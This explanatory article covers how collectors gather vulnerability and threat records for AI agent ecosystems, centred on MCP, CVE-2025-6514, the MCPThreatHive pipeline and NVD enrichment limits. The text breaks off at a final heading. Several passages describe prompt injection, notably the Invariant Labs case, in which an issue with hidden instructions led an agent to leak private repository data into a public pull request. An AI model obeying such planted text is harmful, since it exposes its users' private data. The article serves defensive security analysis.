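# Automated collection of vulnerability and threat data for AI agent ecosystems

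## What is collected, and where the records come from

Programs called collectors automatically fetch reports of security flaws and attacks from many public sources and store them in one database. Security teams rely on collectors because new reports appear in too many places for anyone to check by hand. A growing share of those reports concerns AI agents and the servers and add-ons they depend on. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

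### The parts of an agent ecosystem

An agent that reads and answers one person's email is an application, such as Claude Desktop, with a language model inside it. It uses libraries, which are ready-made code for jobs like opening a network connection. It reaches the mailbox through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic introduced this standard in late 2024. The server might offer one tool for searching the inbox and another for sending a reply. The user can also install a skill, a package of instructions, often with code, that adds an ability such as sorting invoices. Users often install skills and MCP servers from public sites called marketplaces.

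An attacker can exploit each part. A library can mishandle a web address, a server can expose the mailbox to the wrong person, a skill can contain code that copies passwords, and a marketplace can list a fake next to the real thing. Agents also have a weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that the model picks its tools by reading plain-language descriptions that the server supplies. Anyone who can add text to a tool description, document or email that the model reads can influence what it does without touching any code. MCP also doesn't require those descriptions to be signed or pinned to a version, so a server that passed an audit in March can behave differently in April. A database record describes a component as it was on a particular day, so it may no longer match how the component behaves.

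### Code flaws, malicious components and attack techniques

Three different things can go wrong with the email agent. First, the programmer of the MCP server may have forgotten to check the names of attachments, so that a crafted name overwrites a file on the user's computer. This is a flaw in the code, which the programmer can fix. Second, the user may install an email skill whose author wrote it to forward copies of every message to himself. This skill is a malicious component, even though it has no bug. Third, a stranger may send an email that tells the agent to reply with the latest bank statement, and the model may treat this text as an instruction. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. The same email might work against a dozen agents from different companies, so there may be no single product to fix.

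The first of these fits best into the main public system for naming vulnerabilities. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability, with a short record attached. Organisations that may assign CVEs are called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, and follow common rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as one or more exploitable weaknesses "in a Product". Every record must name at least one product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. The attachment bug easily meets all these requirements.

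A skill that its author wrote to be malicious would normally get no CVE, because CVE Numbering Authorities must not treat general-purpose, deliberately malicious code as a vulnerability. They may assign a CVE when somebody has modified a legitimate product to make it malicious, so a popular skill that an attacker took over might get one.

Prompt injection falls in between. Some prompt-injection flaws have CVEs, and the rules forbid a CNA to decide whether to assign one solely because a product uses AI. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists such a flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting platform, with exact version numbers. That was possible because the weakness was in GitLab's own software, whereas the general technique has no version numbers. Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, mention a draft playbook on when flaws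 in AI systems should get CVEs. The working group behind it stressed that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models. A collector that reads only CVE records will therefore gather much more information about code flaws than about anything else.

### From report to scanner: CVE-2025-6514

A flaw in the tool mcp-remote illustrates the ordinary route of a code flaw. Some agent programs can connect only to MCP servers on the same computer, and mcp-remote lets them reach servers elsewhere. When it connects, the remote server may ask the user to log in and send the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in a browser. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), from the software security company JFrog, reported that a malicious server could send a crafted address that made the user's computer run the attacker's commands. Glen Maddern, the tool's main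 maintainer, fixed the problem in version 0.1.16.

JFrog is also a CNA, so it could assign the identifier itself. Under the rules, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign one. If the supplier has no CNA, MITRE, a non-profit that serves as a CNA of last resort, typically assigns the identifier.

The CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) is the official record of this vulnerability. Its time stamps show that JFrog reserved its CVE number on 23 June 2025 and published the record on 9 July at 12:41 UTC. Within half an hour, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a short assessment: no known exploitation, not automatable, total technical impact. At 13:15 the record appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs. The NVD republishes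 CVE records and adds details to some of them, a step called enrichment.

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, keeps an advisory database with identifiers that begin GHSA. GitHub's *mcp-remote exposed to OS command injection via untrusted MCP server connections* (2025) appeared at 15:30, and GitHub finished reviewing it at 18:08. In a review, GitHub staff check an advisory and match it to a software package. The advisory gave 0.1.16 as the fixed version, while the CVE record had only listed the affected versions, up to 0.1.15. It also listed the CVE number as an alias, a second identifier for the same vulnerability. Reviewed advisories can trigger Dependabot alerts, GitHub's automatic warnings to projects that use a vulnerable package. Most advisories have not been reviewed. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review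 Pipeline*, counted 23,563 reviewed advisories among 288,604 in August 2025.

The records finally reach scanners, which compare the names and versions of a project's packages with a database and warn the developer about matches. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting mcp-remote package, versions >=0.0.5 <0.1.16* (2025) is dated 14 July and recommends upgrading. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), an entry in another scanner's database, cites the GitHub advisory as a source.

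So the warning went from JFrog to at least one commercial scanner in five days, without NIST's analysis. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a page that combines several databases, gives the NVD status as "Awaiting Analysis", with a modification date of 10 July 2025, the day after publication. Another OpenCVE installation gives the status as "Deferred", with a modification date of 15 April 2026, the day NIST began to limit enrichment.

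### The fields a program needs

People can understand roughly what is wrong from the one-sentence description in a CVE record, but software depends on the structured fields, mainly three of them.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, expresses severity as a number from 0 to 10. JFrog gave this flaw 9.6. The score is calculated from a short code, which records that the attack comes over a network, is not complex and needs no account on the victim's machine, but does need the user to act, in this case by connecting to the malicious server. Without a score, a program cannot sort records by severity or apply a rule such as "alert someone at 9 or above". Scores can be wrong. In April 2026 NIST announced that about 4,500 records in its *National Vulnerability Database* had miscalculated scores under the newest version of CVSS, nearly all of them too high.

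Severity also doesn't measure how likely a flaw is to be exploited, which OpenCVE lists separately as an estimate called EPSS. A week after this "critical" flaw was published, its EPSS estimate was 0.00044, or 0.044 per cent.

CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a numbered list of types of mistake. The flaw in mcp-remote is CWE-78, the injection of operating system commands. Without this field, a program can only guess from the descriptions how many MCP servers share the same kind of mistake. Choosing a number for newer kinds of attack takes some judgment. Prompt injection has an entry, CWE-1427, but according to guidance that CIRCL reproduces, another number may fit better when the text came from a third party the system should not have trusted, as with the stranger's email.

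Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is a standard format for product names. GitLab's CPE begins `cpe:2.3:a:gitlab:gitlab`, where "a" means application and the next two parts are the vendor and the product. A company that lists its software in this format can automatically check the whole list against a vulnerability database. If a vulnerability's entry has no CPE, the check finds no match for it, even if the company runs the vulnerable software.

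JFrog's record has a CVSS score and a CWE number but no CPE. It identifies mcp-remote by its package name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, so a scanner must be able to match npm names to use it. Since 17 June 2026, the NVD has also passed on the list of affected software from the original CVE record, which helps collectors that can read it.

Copying a record from one database to another can lose even good data. *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) is a CVE record converted automatically for OSV, an open database of flaws in open-source software. It has no package name, only a link to a code repository whose owner differs from the one JFrog names.

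### Where a collector looks

Database interfaces are the natural starting point. The NVD and GitHub both let a program request records already divided into fields and fetch only those that have changed since its last request. These databases contain only what someone has filed. A collector that relies on modification dates can also be flooded with records, as when the NVD's June 2026 update marked about 95% of its database as changed.

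RSS feeds are machine-readable lists of the newest posts on a site. MCPThreatHive, the collector that Shen and colleagues built, reads the feeds of three security news sites and blogs and two listings of new research papers. These feeds are good sources for attack techniques, which can be reported without reference to a specific product or identifier. But news items seldom include the version numbers a scanner needs, and several outlets may cover the same flaw.

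Code repositories hold a project's software, fixes, bug reports and sometimes repository advisories, which the maintainers publish on the project's GitHub page. A collector can find a flaw there before any database lists it, or scan the code for flaws that nobody has reported. This material can be hard to interpret because a developer may describe a security fix as routine tidying, and code that looks dangerous may never handle input an attacker controls.

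Marketplaces show what people can install, often with the author's name and the files. They are the obvious place to look for malicious skills, which the CVE rules mostly exclude. But a listing doesn't indicate whether a skill is malicious, so the collector has to assess the files itself, and if the marketplace has removed a skill, there may be nothing left to examine. MCPThreatHive uses web search, RSS feeds, the NVD and GitHub advisories, but not marketplaces.

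Web search covers the most sources but is the least reliable. For example, MCPProxy's *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, told companies to expect many new CVEs from a CNA dedicated to MCP. *Industry Leadership*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, which had just become that CNA, gives the initial scope as vulnerabilities in the Alliance's own software. A collector that found only the blog post would record the wrong scope for the CNA.

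### Missing, repeated and false records

A coverage gap is a real vulnerability or threat that is missing from the collected data. For example, a database that draws only on CVEs would not include the malicious email skill.

Duplicates are records of the same vulnerability or threat that a database counts separately. Vulners' *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a page on a site that gathers security data, lists 14 related entries for the mcp-remote flaw, including Chinese, European and American database records and what looks like an advertisement for a webinar. Their dates run from 17 June to 3 October 2025, so matching by date would not group them. Aliases, which are other identifiers for the same flaw, help where databases supply them. People also disagree about what counts as one vulnerability. The CVE rules distinguish problems by whether they can be fixed independently, but in *VDB Woes* (2026),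 Jericho, who has collected vulnerabilities since 1993, recalls arguments over a single disclosure that occupied half a team for days or weeks.

Noise means records that are irrelevant, unexploitable or false. Jericho blames the source material, which he calls "often error-prone and incomplete", more than the people who compile it. Coverage of the mcp-remote flaw also produced noise. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw in mcp-remote exposes AI systems to compromise* correctly reported that users had downloaded the package more than 437,000 times. Social media posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) misreported this as 437,000 "compromised" environments. A download doesn't show that an environment was compromised, and a single developer can account for many downloads. One of the posts came from JFrog's own account, so a filter that keeps only reputable authors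 would have let this error through.

Precision and recall measure how well a collector works. Precision is the share of collected records that are right, and recall is the share of the right records that were collected. Suppose that 20 real flaws affect a company's agents, and its collector stores 25 records. Five are noise, and the other 20 describe only 16 different flaws because four are duplicates. After merging the duplicates, the company has 21 records, of which 16 are right, so precision is 16/21, or about 76%. Recall is 16/20, or 80%, because four flaws are missing. If the company hadn't merged the duplicates, it would have counted 20 genuine records for 20 real flaws and not noticed that any were missing.

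In this example somebody knew there were 20 flaws. In practice, a team can estimate precision by checking a sample of its records by hand, but measuring recall requires a complete list of real cases, and no such list exists. Teams usually use a smaller set of known cases instead, which tends to leave out the ones nobody reported.

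## MCPThreatHive, a pipeline from public sources to a threat database

In April 2026, Shen and colleagues released MCPThreatHive, an open-source program that collects information on threats to MCP servers and the agents that use them. It handles every step from search query to database. A language model writes the queries, scores the results for relevance and sorts them by type of threat. The program then merges duplicates and displays the results on a dashboard. The published description gives the thresholds and formulas, so a reader can work through several of the steps by hand and see where they go wrong.

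### Gathering and filtering

Besides the NVD and GitHub's advisories, the collector uses DuckDuckGo web searches and five RSS feeds. The feeds come from Krebs on Security, The Hacker News, Schneier on Security and two sections of the preprint server arXiv (cryptography and security, and artificial intelligence). Most of this material is unrelated to MCP, and later steps have to filter it out.

The model that writes the search queries starts from a list of 38 known threat types. Its queries range from broad ones, such as "MCP security vulnerabilities", to narrow ones, such as "MCP tool description poisoning in Claude Desktop". If a query returns fewer results than a set minimum, the program loosens the wording and tries again. Shen and colleagues write that this prevents coverage gaps for rare threats, but a narrow query that finds only two pages may have found everything there is. Loosening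 it brings in pages on neighbouring subjects, which meets the minimum without necessarily closing a gap. The narrow queries also can't target an attack that isn't on the list, a weakness they share with keywords that people choose by hand. Such an attack can still turn up through the broad queries or the feeds.

The program converts everything it finds into one format, with an identifier, a title, the content, the source's address, the type of source, the time of collection and a relevance score. This keeps the later steps simple because they can treat a CVE record and a blog post in the same way. However, the format has no field for a severity score, a weakness type or a list of affected versions, so if a CVE record includes these details, they can be kept only as part of the text.

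A model gives each item a relevance score from 0 to 1, and only items above 0.70 go on to the next step. Administrators can change this threshold. A higher one would keep out more noise but lose more real threats. For example, many MCP servers might use an ordinary networking library that has a flaw. The flaw's CVE record might not mention agents at all, so the model could reasonably give it a low score, and the collector would drop it. Shen and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.70. Testing that choice would require labeling a few hundred items by hand and counting how many relevant ones are lost at each threshold.

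### The 38 threat types

Shen, Toyoda and Leung published the list of threat types in *MCP-38* (2026), a month before they released the collector. They compiled it by going through the protocol layer by layer and asking what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each. They then compared the candidates with existing lists of threats and gave no new number to those that another list already described fully. They merged candidates that shared a root cause and point of attack, and split any that covered different mechanisms or needed different defences. Finally, they kept only threats with documented evidence of a successful attack, in a laboratory or in real use.

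The resulting types are numbered MCP-01 to MCP-38. MCP-07, for example, is command injection, and its evidence includes the flaw in mcp-remote. MCP-16 is the "rug pull", in which a server changes its behaviour after users have started trusting it. MCP-23 is approval fatigue, which happens when an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests.

Shen and colleagues list direct prompt injection (MCP-19) and indirect prompt injection (MCP-20) as separate types because they require different detection methods. In direct injection, the harmful instruction is in the user's own input. In indirect injection, it is in something the agent reads while working, such as a stranger's email.

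The threat types overlap. The mcp-remote flaw, for example, is also evidence for MCP-37, escape from a sandbox, so adding up the threats of each type would count some flaws more than once. Some types describe a missing defence rather than an attack. MCP-38, for instance, is the lack of any log of what an agent did. A collector that relies on news and vulnerability records is unlikely to find many reports of missing logs, even if the problem is common.

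### Classifying in batches

The pipeline sends items above the relevance threshold to a language model in batches of three to five. The prompt requires the model to reason in a fixed order before it answers. The model first identifies the stage of the agent's work at which the attack happens, such as choosing a tool or handling the tool's reply. It then assigns numbers from the list of 38 and a category from STRIDE, an older Microsoft scheme whose six categories include spoofing, tampering and information disclosure. Next it estimates several risk factors, and finally it checks that its verbal rating agrees with its numerical one. It may rate a threat critical only if the score exceeds 9.0 and the attack involves remote code execution, data theft or the compromise of a critical asset. Shen and colleagues say such constraints make wrong risk levels less common, but they don't give figures.

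OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of the ten main risks for language-model applications and for agents, which compliance teams use in their reports. MCPThreatHive uses a fixed table to convert each MCP-38 number the model picks into categories from the two lists, so the model can't invent a category. If the model picks the wrong number, the table still converts it, and the OWASP categories can be wrong too.

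The model should return its answer as JSON, a text format in which brackets and quotation marks separate the fields. Reasoning models use part of their permitted output for reasoning, and Shen and colleagues found during development that a low limit cut answers off partway. They now allow up to 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch. The program first tries to read the answer as it stands. If that fails, it adds the missing closing brackets. If the answer is still unreadable, it searches the text for sequences of known field names and recovers the records it can recognise.

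Suppose the model is processing five articles and its output is cut off during the fourth. The repair saves three records and perhaps part of the fourth, but nothing about the fifth article. The paper describes no step that sends the fifth article back to the model. Unless the software does so anyway, the database will lack a threat that the collector had already found and classified as relevant.

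The sample settings in MCPThreatHive's installation guide use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, the model chooses its words partly at random, so the same article can get different labels on different runs. Users can substitute a newer model, but they would need a set of labelled articles to measure how much it helps.

### The risk score

Each threat also gets a risk score from 0 to 10. The default formula, which users can change, starts with a weighted sum:

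R = 0.35 × L/7 + 0.30 × S + 0.20 × I + 0.15 × D

Here L is the severity on a seven-level scale, S the probability that the attack succeeds, I a value for how long its effects last, and D a value for how easy the attack is. For direct prompt injection, Shen and colleagues use L = 6, S = 0.85, I = 0.75 and D = 1.0, which gives 0.855. They multiply this by 1.20, because the attack works through the model's interpretation of language, and then by 10 to get 10.26. The formula caps the score at 10.0.

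Because of the cap, every threat with a base score above about 0.83 ends up at exactly 10.0 with the same multiplier, so an analyst can't use the score to decide which of them to deal with first. Researchers have measured the success rate of some established techniques, but for a newly reported threat the model's estimate is only a guess.

### Merging repeated entries

The program stores threats in an ordinary database and in Neo4j, a graph database that represents items as nodes and the relations between them as edges. A node can stand for an article, a threat, a CVE number, a tool, a countermeasure or one of the 38 types. An edge might record that one threat leads to another. An analyst can then search for every tool an attacker could reach from a given starting point.

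Such a query works only if each thing has a single node. If one article mentions "prompt injection" and another "prompt injections", the graph might end up with two nodes, each with some of the edges. The program therefore compares every new name with those it already has. Names that are identical apart from capitalization count as the same. For the rest, it splits each name into overlapping three-character pieces, so "prompt" becomes "pro", "rom", "omp" and "mpt". It then calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct pieces the two names share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

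At 0.75 or above, the program merges the two names automatically. From 0.50 up to 0.75, it uses a language model to check whether they are "the same security concept". Below 0.50, they stay separate.

"Prompt injection" has 14 different pieces, including those that contain the space. The plural has the same 14 plus "ons", so the similarity is 14/15, or 0.93, and the program correctly merges them. The same calculation gives worse results for other pairs:

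| Names compared | Shared pieces / all pieces | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prompt injection" and "prompt injections" | 14/15 | 0.93 | merged |
| "direct prompt injection" and "indirect prompt injection" | 20/22 | 0.91 | merged |
| CVE-2026-51302 and CVE-2026-51303 | 11/13 | 0.85 | merged |
| "prompt injection" and "prompt injection attack" | 14/21 | 0.67 | the model decides |
| "tool poisoning" and "tool description poisoning" | 11/25 | 0.44 | kept separate |
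| "prompt injection" and "PI attack" | 0/21 | 0.00 | kept separate |

The taxonomy separates direct and indirect prompt injection, but their names differ by only two letters, so the program merges them without calling the model. Raising the threshold would hardly help, because the plural, which should merge, scores only slightly higher at 0.93. A threshold between the two scores would handle both pairs correctly but block most other useful merges. Comparing three-character pieces measures similarity in spelling, and a two-letter prefix can reverse a word's meaning. A simple rule against merging threats with different MCP-38 numbers would have prevented this mistake, since the model has already assigned those numbers by then.

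Shen and colleagues give "PI attack" as an example of a name that the model would recognise as a variant of "prompt injection". But the two names share no three-character sequence, so their similarity score is 0 and the program never sends the pair to the model. Other abbreviations will usually fail in the same way. The model receives only pairs that already look fairly similar, although it would be most useful for names that look different and mean the same thing.

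CVE numbers may be the most affected. Shen and colleagues describe how pattern matching extracts these identifiers from the text and how the three-part check then handles incoming entities, but they mention no exception for identifiers. If the software follows this description, it will merge vulnerabilities whose numbers differ only in the last digit. All ten numbers from CVE-2026-51300 to CVE-2026-51309 would end up as one entry. A user who looked up one of them might then read about the wrong product, and removing supposed duplicates would leave the other nine effectively missing. Matching by identifier is reliable only if the program requires the whole identifier to match exactly.

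Other systems handle this more cautiously. Neo4j's *Entity resolution and deduplication*, a guide for another of the company's tools, recommends using stable identifiers where they exist and choosing thresholds from pairs that people have labelled. For doubtful pairs, that tool keeps two nodes and links them with a note that they may be the same, so a person can decide later and a wrong guess does little harm. The system in *CTINexus* (2024), built for ordinary threat reports, sorts names by type before comparing their meanings, so it doesn't merge a tool with a threat of the same name. Sorting by type wouldn't separate direct from indirect prompt injection, since both are threats, but comparing meanings could at least match an abbreviation with its full form. *BEACON* (2026) describes fixed rules for each type of technical indicator, such as removing the brackets that analysts put into malicious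 domain names to keep people from clicking on them.

The three-part check also applies to names in the graph, but the paper describes no similar check for articles. If five sites report the same flaw, the collector may store five items, and each can produce one or more threats. These threats all link to the same CVE node only if all five articles give the CVE number. The duplicates could distort the dashboard's main chart, a grid of attack types in which each cell's colour represents the sum of its risk scores. A heavily reported flaw may therefore look like several flaws. A second display uses the highest score, so repetition wouldn't affect it.

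### A test on one known incident

Shen and colleagues evaluate MCPThreatHive in two ways. The first is a table comparing it with five other tools on ten features. MCPThreatHive fully supports six, partly supports one and lacks three: intercepting an agent's traffic, asking a person for approval and simulating attacks. It is the only tool in the table with continuous threat intelligence and the only one that uses the MCP-38 taxonomy, which Shen and colleagues also wrote.

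The table describes accurately enough what the software is for, but it doesn't measure how well any of it works. The five rivals are scanners, a traffic filter and a benchmark, and none is designed to gather threat reports. The table omits collectors such as MISP and OpenCTI, which Shen and colleagues discuss elsewhere as platforms for network threats. "Continuous" also needs some qualification. The installation guide instructs users to press the "Gather Intel" button after starting the program, because the dashboard stays empty until they do. The paper describes this first collection as a manual step, after which the system can process updates incrementally.

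In the taxonomy paper, Shen and colleagues checked which of the 38 types five existing security tools could detect. They put the combined coverage at no more than 18 types, though the types they list for the individual tools come to only ten. None of the tools covered indirect prompt injection. MCPThreatHive has a label for each of the 38 types, but the MCPThreatHive paper doesn't report how many of them the pipeline has found threats for.

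The other part of the evaluation follows a single incident through the pipeline. The security company Invariant Labs published the original account, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, on 26 May 2025. Its researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. They posted an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository and hid instructions for an AI agent in it. Then they asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a publicly visible pull request (a proposed change to the code). The leaked details included the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

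Nobody had tampered with the tools. Invariant Labs stressed that the fault was not in the code of GitHub's server and that GitHub couldn't fix it by patching the server alone. That makes it a good test case, because this sort of threat fits badly into a database of products and versions.

Shen and colleagues fed the pipeline an article about the incident from the news site Cybernews. The collector found it with the query "GitHub MCP prompt injection private repository", and the model gave it a relevance score of 0.94. The model then assigned the labels MCP-20 (indirect prompt injection) and MCP-24 (data exfiltration through a tool's output). It also identified a two-step chain in which one tool read the planted text and another leaked the data. The program added four nodes and three edges to the graph. Shen and colleagues conclude that the labels match those of the security experts.

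The labels are sensible, and the trace shows that the parts can work together from beginning to end. But the query named the product, the type of attack and the target, so only someone who already knew about the incident could have written it. The test therefore doesn't show whether the collector would have found the incident in May 2025, which is what a security team would want to know.

This incident is also an easy test of the classifier, because Shen and colleagues cite it in their taxonomy as evidence for both MCP-20 and MCP-24. It helped define the two categories the model was supposed to put it in, so a good match is less impressive than it would be for an unfamiliar attack. It is also only one incident, and a classifier that was right half the time would have a 50% chance of classifying it correctly.

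Shen and colleagues describe a crafted file and stolen access tokens, whereas Invariant Labs used an issue and leaked personal information. The labels are broad enough to fit both versions, so a record can have correct labels and still get other details wrong.

The OWASP categories are also incomplete. Using a fixed table prevents invented categories, but real ones can still be left out. In the published mapping, MCP-20 belongs to four categories, including "Data & Model Poisoning" and "Memory & Context Poisoning", but neither of these two appears in the trace. Either the software uses a shorter table than the one in the taxonomy paper, or a processing step dropped the categories.

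This test couldn't have exposed most of the pipeline's possible errors. The input contained no irrelevant articles, so the test couldn't measure how much noise gets past the threshold, and it included only one article about the incident, so the program had no second version to merge. *CTINexus*, by comparison, reports separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number, for four of its steps: 87.65% for extracting facts from reports, 89.94% for sorting names by type, 99.80% for merging them and 90.99% for predicting missing links. Similar figures for MCPThreatHive would show which part most needs work.

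### Stated limits, and the question of truth

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the pipeline on only one incident, and they call for measuring precision and recall on a larger labelled collection. They expect the model to assign some wrong risk levels despite the checks. It may misread reports that use unusual terms or aren't in English. It may also flag legitimate security-testing tools as malicious, because descriptions of such tools are full of aggressive language. They therefore want a qualified analyst to review the output before anyone uses it to block a server.

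The MCPThreatHive paper lists monitoring two MCP server marketplaces, Smithery and Glama, as future work, although its taxonomy already draws on reports of poisoned tool descriptions from both sites. For now, a malicious server on either site can enter the database only after somebody writes about it in a source that the collector monitors.

The pipeline also has no step for judging whether a report is true. Its relevance score measures only whether an item is about threats to MCP, so a false report can still score well. OffSeq's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a record in an automated threat database, is an example of an on-topic but unreliable report. It dates from the day after the GitHub incident was disclosed and was based on a Reddit post that linked to the original disclosure. Its AI-written analysis includes a wrong guess that MCP means "Multi-Cloud Platform or Multi-Component Platform".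 It also advises companies to apply any forthcoming patches and lists eight European countries as affected, although the attack does not depend on geography.

MCP Market's *GitHub MCP Exploited* is less accurate. MCP Market presents it as a summary of the same post, but it says that Invariant Labs fixed a flaw in its own repository that let attackers reach files outside the permitted folder. The post describes no such flaw. If MCPThreatHive collected this page, the model could correctly classify the supposed flaw as MCP-08, path traversal, and the database would contain a well-labelled threat that never existed. An invented CVE in the usual format could enter the database just as easily.

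The later steps wouldn't catch such an error. When the model checks its verbal rating against its score, it compares two of its own answers. *BEACON* goes further by having every proposed entry verified before it enters the graph and telling the model not to add anything from its own knowledge. This should keep the database faithful to the report, but the report itself may be wrong. A reader would have to go to the original post to find the mistakes in OffSeq's and MCP Market's pages, which would take a few minutes because both name Invariant Labs' website as the source. Shen and colleagues describe no step in which the program traces a report back to its source.

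## How the NVD and GitHub decide which records to process

Collectors such as MCPThreatHive take many of their records from the NVD and GitHub's advisory database. NIST, which runs the NVD, and GitHub both employ people to check and complete these records, but neither can do this for all of them. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE in the NVD. GitHub reviews only advisories about certain kinds of software package, and in 2026 even those began to wait weeks for review.

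### The CVEs that NIST still enriches

NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would give priority to CVEs that meet certain criteria and leave the others without enrichment for now. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists three groups that qualify:

- CVEs in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. NIST aims to enrich these within one business day.
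- CVEs in software that the US federal government uses.
- CVEs in critical software, as a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity defines it.

Flaws in open-source packages rarely get into the KEV catalog. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* finds that only 18 of the roughly 4,100 advisories GitHub reviewed in 2025, or about 0.4%, match entries in the catalog. A flaw in an open-source agent tool can enter the catalog only after someone has noticed an attack that exploits it, which is late for a team that wants to prevent such attacks.

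The definition of critical software is much broader, covering software that runs with elevated privileges, has direct access to networking or computing resources, or controls access to data, and software that directly depends on such a component. An MCP server that reads a mailbox arguably qualifies. But Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists categories from the policy that include identity systems, operating systems and container environments, which are the infrastructure of large organisations. NIST could reasonably decide either way about the server. A CVE record also has no field for whether a federal agency runs the product, so a collector can't work out in advance which CVEs NIST will enrich.

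### The rest, and the old backlog

The NVD still lists every CVE, typically within an hour of publication. NIST labels CVEs outside the three groups "Lowest Priority" or "Not Scheduled" (its announcement uses both names). NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular CVE, which it will do "as resources allow".

NIST also moved its backlog into this category, including every CVE that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026 and was still waiting for analysis. This made the queue much shorter that day, although nobody had analysed the records removed from it. None of them were in the KEV catalog. NIST may return to some of them under the new criteria, but it has set no date.

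NIST has also stopped reanalysing enriched CVEs every time somebody modifies them. It now does so only if it knows of a modification that materially affects the enrichment. If a maintainer corrects a record to add older vulnerable versions and NIST doesn't notice, the NVD's product data will stay wrong.

### One severity score instead of two

NIST used to score the severity of every CVE itself, even if the CNA had already supplied a score. It no longer does this routinely and calls the old practice a duplication of effort.

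*Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General at the U.S. Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, provides some support for this. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVEs included a severity score, and CISA added scores to submissions without one. The office also tested how often two people agree when they score the same flaw. Two of its three cybersecurity specialists scored each vulnerability in a random sample of 72. Of the 69 with usable results, the two specialists produced the same scoring code for only eight, or 12%.

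This test was strict because the specialists had to agree on every part of the code, even though two different codes can produce similar scores. NIST also objected that its own analysts train for several months and double-check every score. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat any single score as the correct one.

A second score was still useful because it exposed disagreements. The NVD and GitHub give different scores to nearly 1,500 CVEs, according to a summary on the aggregator daily.dev of an article by the security company Socket. If a record has only one score, a collector can't tell whether another analyst would have scored it differently.

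### Growth, and what else went wrong

NIST attributes the new policy to the growth in CVEs. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. It says the new rules let it concentrate on flaws that could do widespread damage while it develops automated systems.

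The Office of Inspector General puts much of the blame for the NVD's backlog on NIST's management. The backlog began in February 2024, when the contract for the analysts lapsed. NIST had known since July 2022 that the existing contractor couldn't take part in the renewal, but it didn't award a new contract until May 2024, and the new team wasn't fully trained until November. CISA had also stopped funding the NVD. In the 2023 financial year it had paid nearly $3.8 million, about half of the NVD's budget.

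NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, which would have required processing about 6,200 CVEs a month. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the watchdog estimated that even a full team working on nothing else could have processed about 5,300. The backlog grew from around 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

The two explanations are compatible, since the lapsed contract created the backlog and the growth in submissions then made it very hard to clear. The watchdog's findings are also a reason to check whether NIST meets its new targets. NIST says it has always prioritised CVEs in the KEV catalog, but it took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of the 226 that it had not yet analysed when CISA added them.

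In May 2026 the watchdog projected that the year's total would exceed 60,000 CVEs, nearly ten times the figure of a decade earlier. That projection now looks low. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a study with co-authors at NIST, found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025 without keeping up, so a doubling would mean well over 80,000. The share rated critical or high also grew, so teams that read only the severe ones have more to read too.

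### What a filter misses

The flaw in mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514, shows how this affects a collector. NIST still hadn't analysed it when it set the backlog aside, nine months after JFrog published the record. The useful fields all came from JFrog, which had supplied no CPE. Whether a collector finds the flaw in the NVD depends on how it filters the records:

| Filter | Result for CVE-2025-6514 |
|---|---|
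| Product name in CPE format | missed, because the record has no CPE |
| Severity of 9.0 or more, using only NIST's scores | missed, because NIST gave it no score |
| Severity of 9.0 or more, using anyone's scores | found, with JFrog's score of 9.6 |
| Only records that NIST has analysed | missed |
| Package name in the CNA's list of affected software | found, since the NVD began passing on these lists in June 2026 |

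A badly designed collector would miss this flaw without warning. An empty score field fails a test for scores of at least 9.0, so the program would treat a critical vulnerability like a trivial one. It should instead record the severity as unknown and look for a score elsewhere.

The missing CPE is harder to replace. According to the Office of Inspector General, CISA produced CPE data for a few months but stopped in December 2024, partly because the work took so long. That left NIST as the only government source. Some vendors try to write their own CPEs, but even large ones struggle with the format, so NIST's analysts have to redo the entries. For a small agent tool, the best substitute is usually the package name in GitHub's database.

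### Why GitHub has reviewed only 8%

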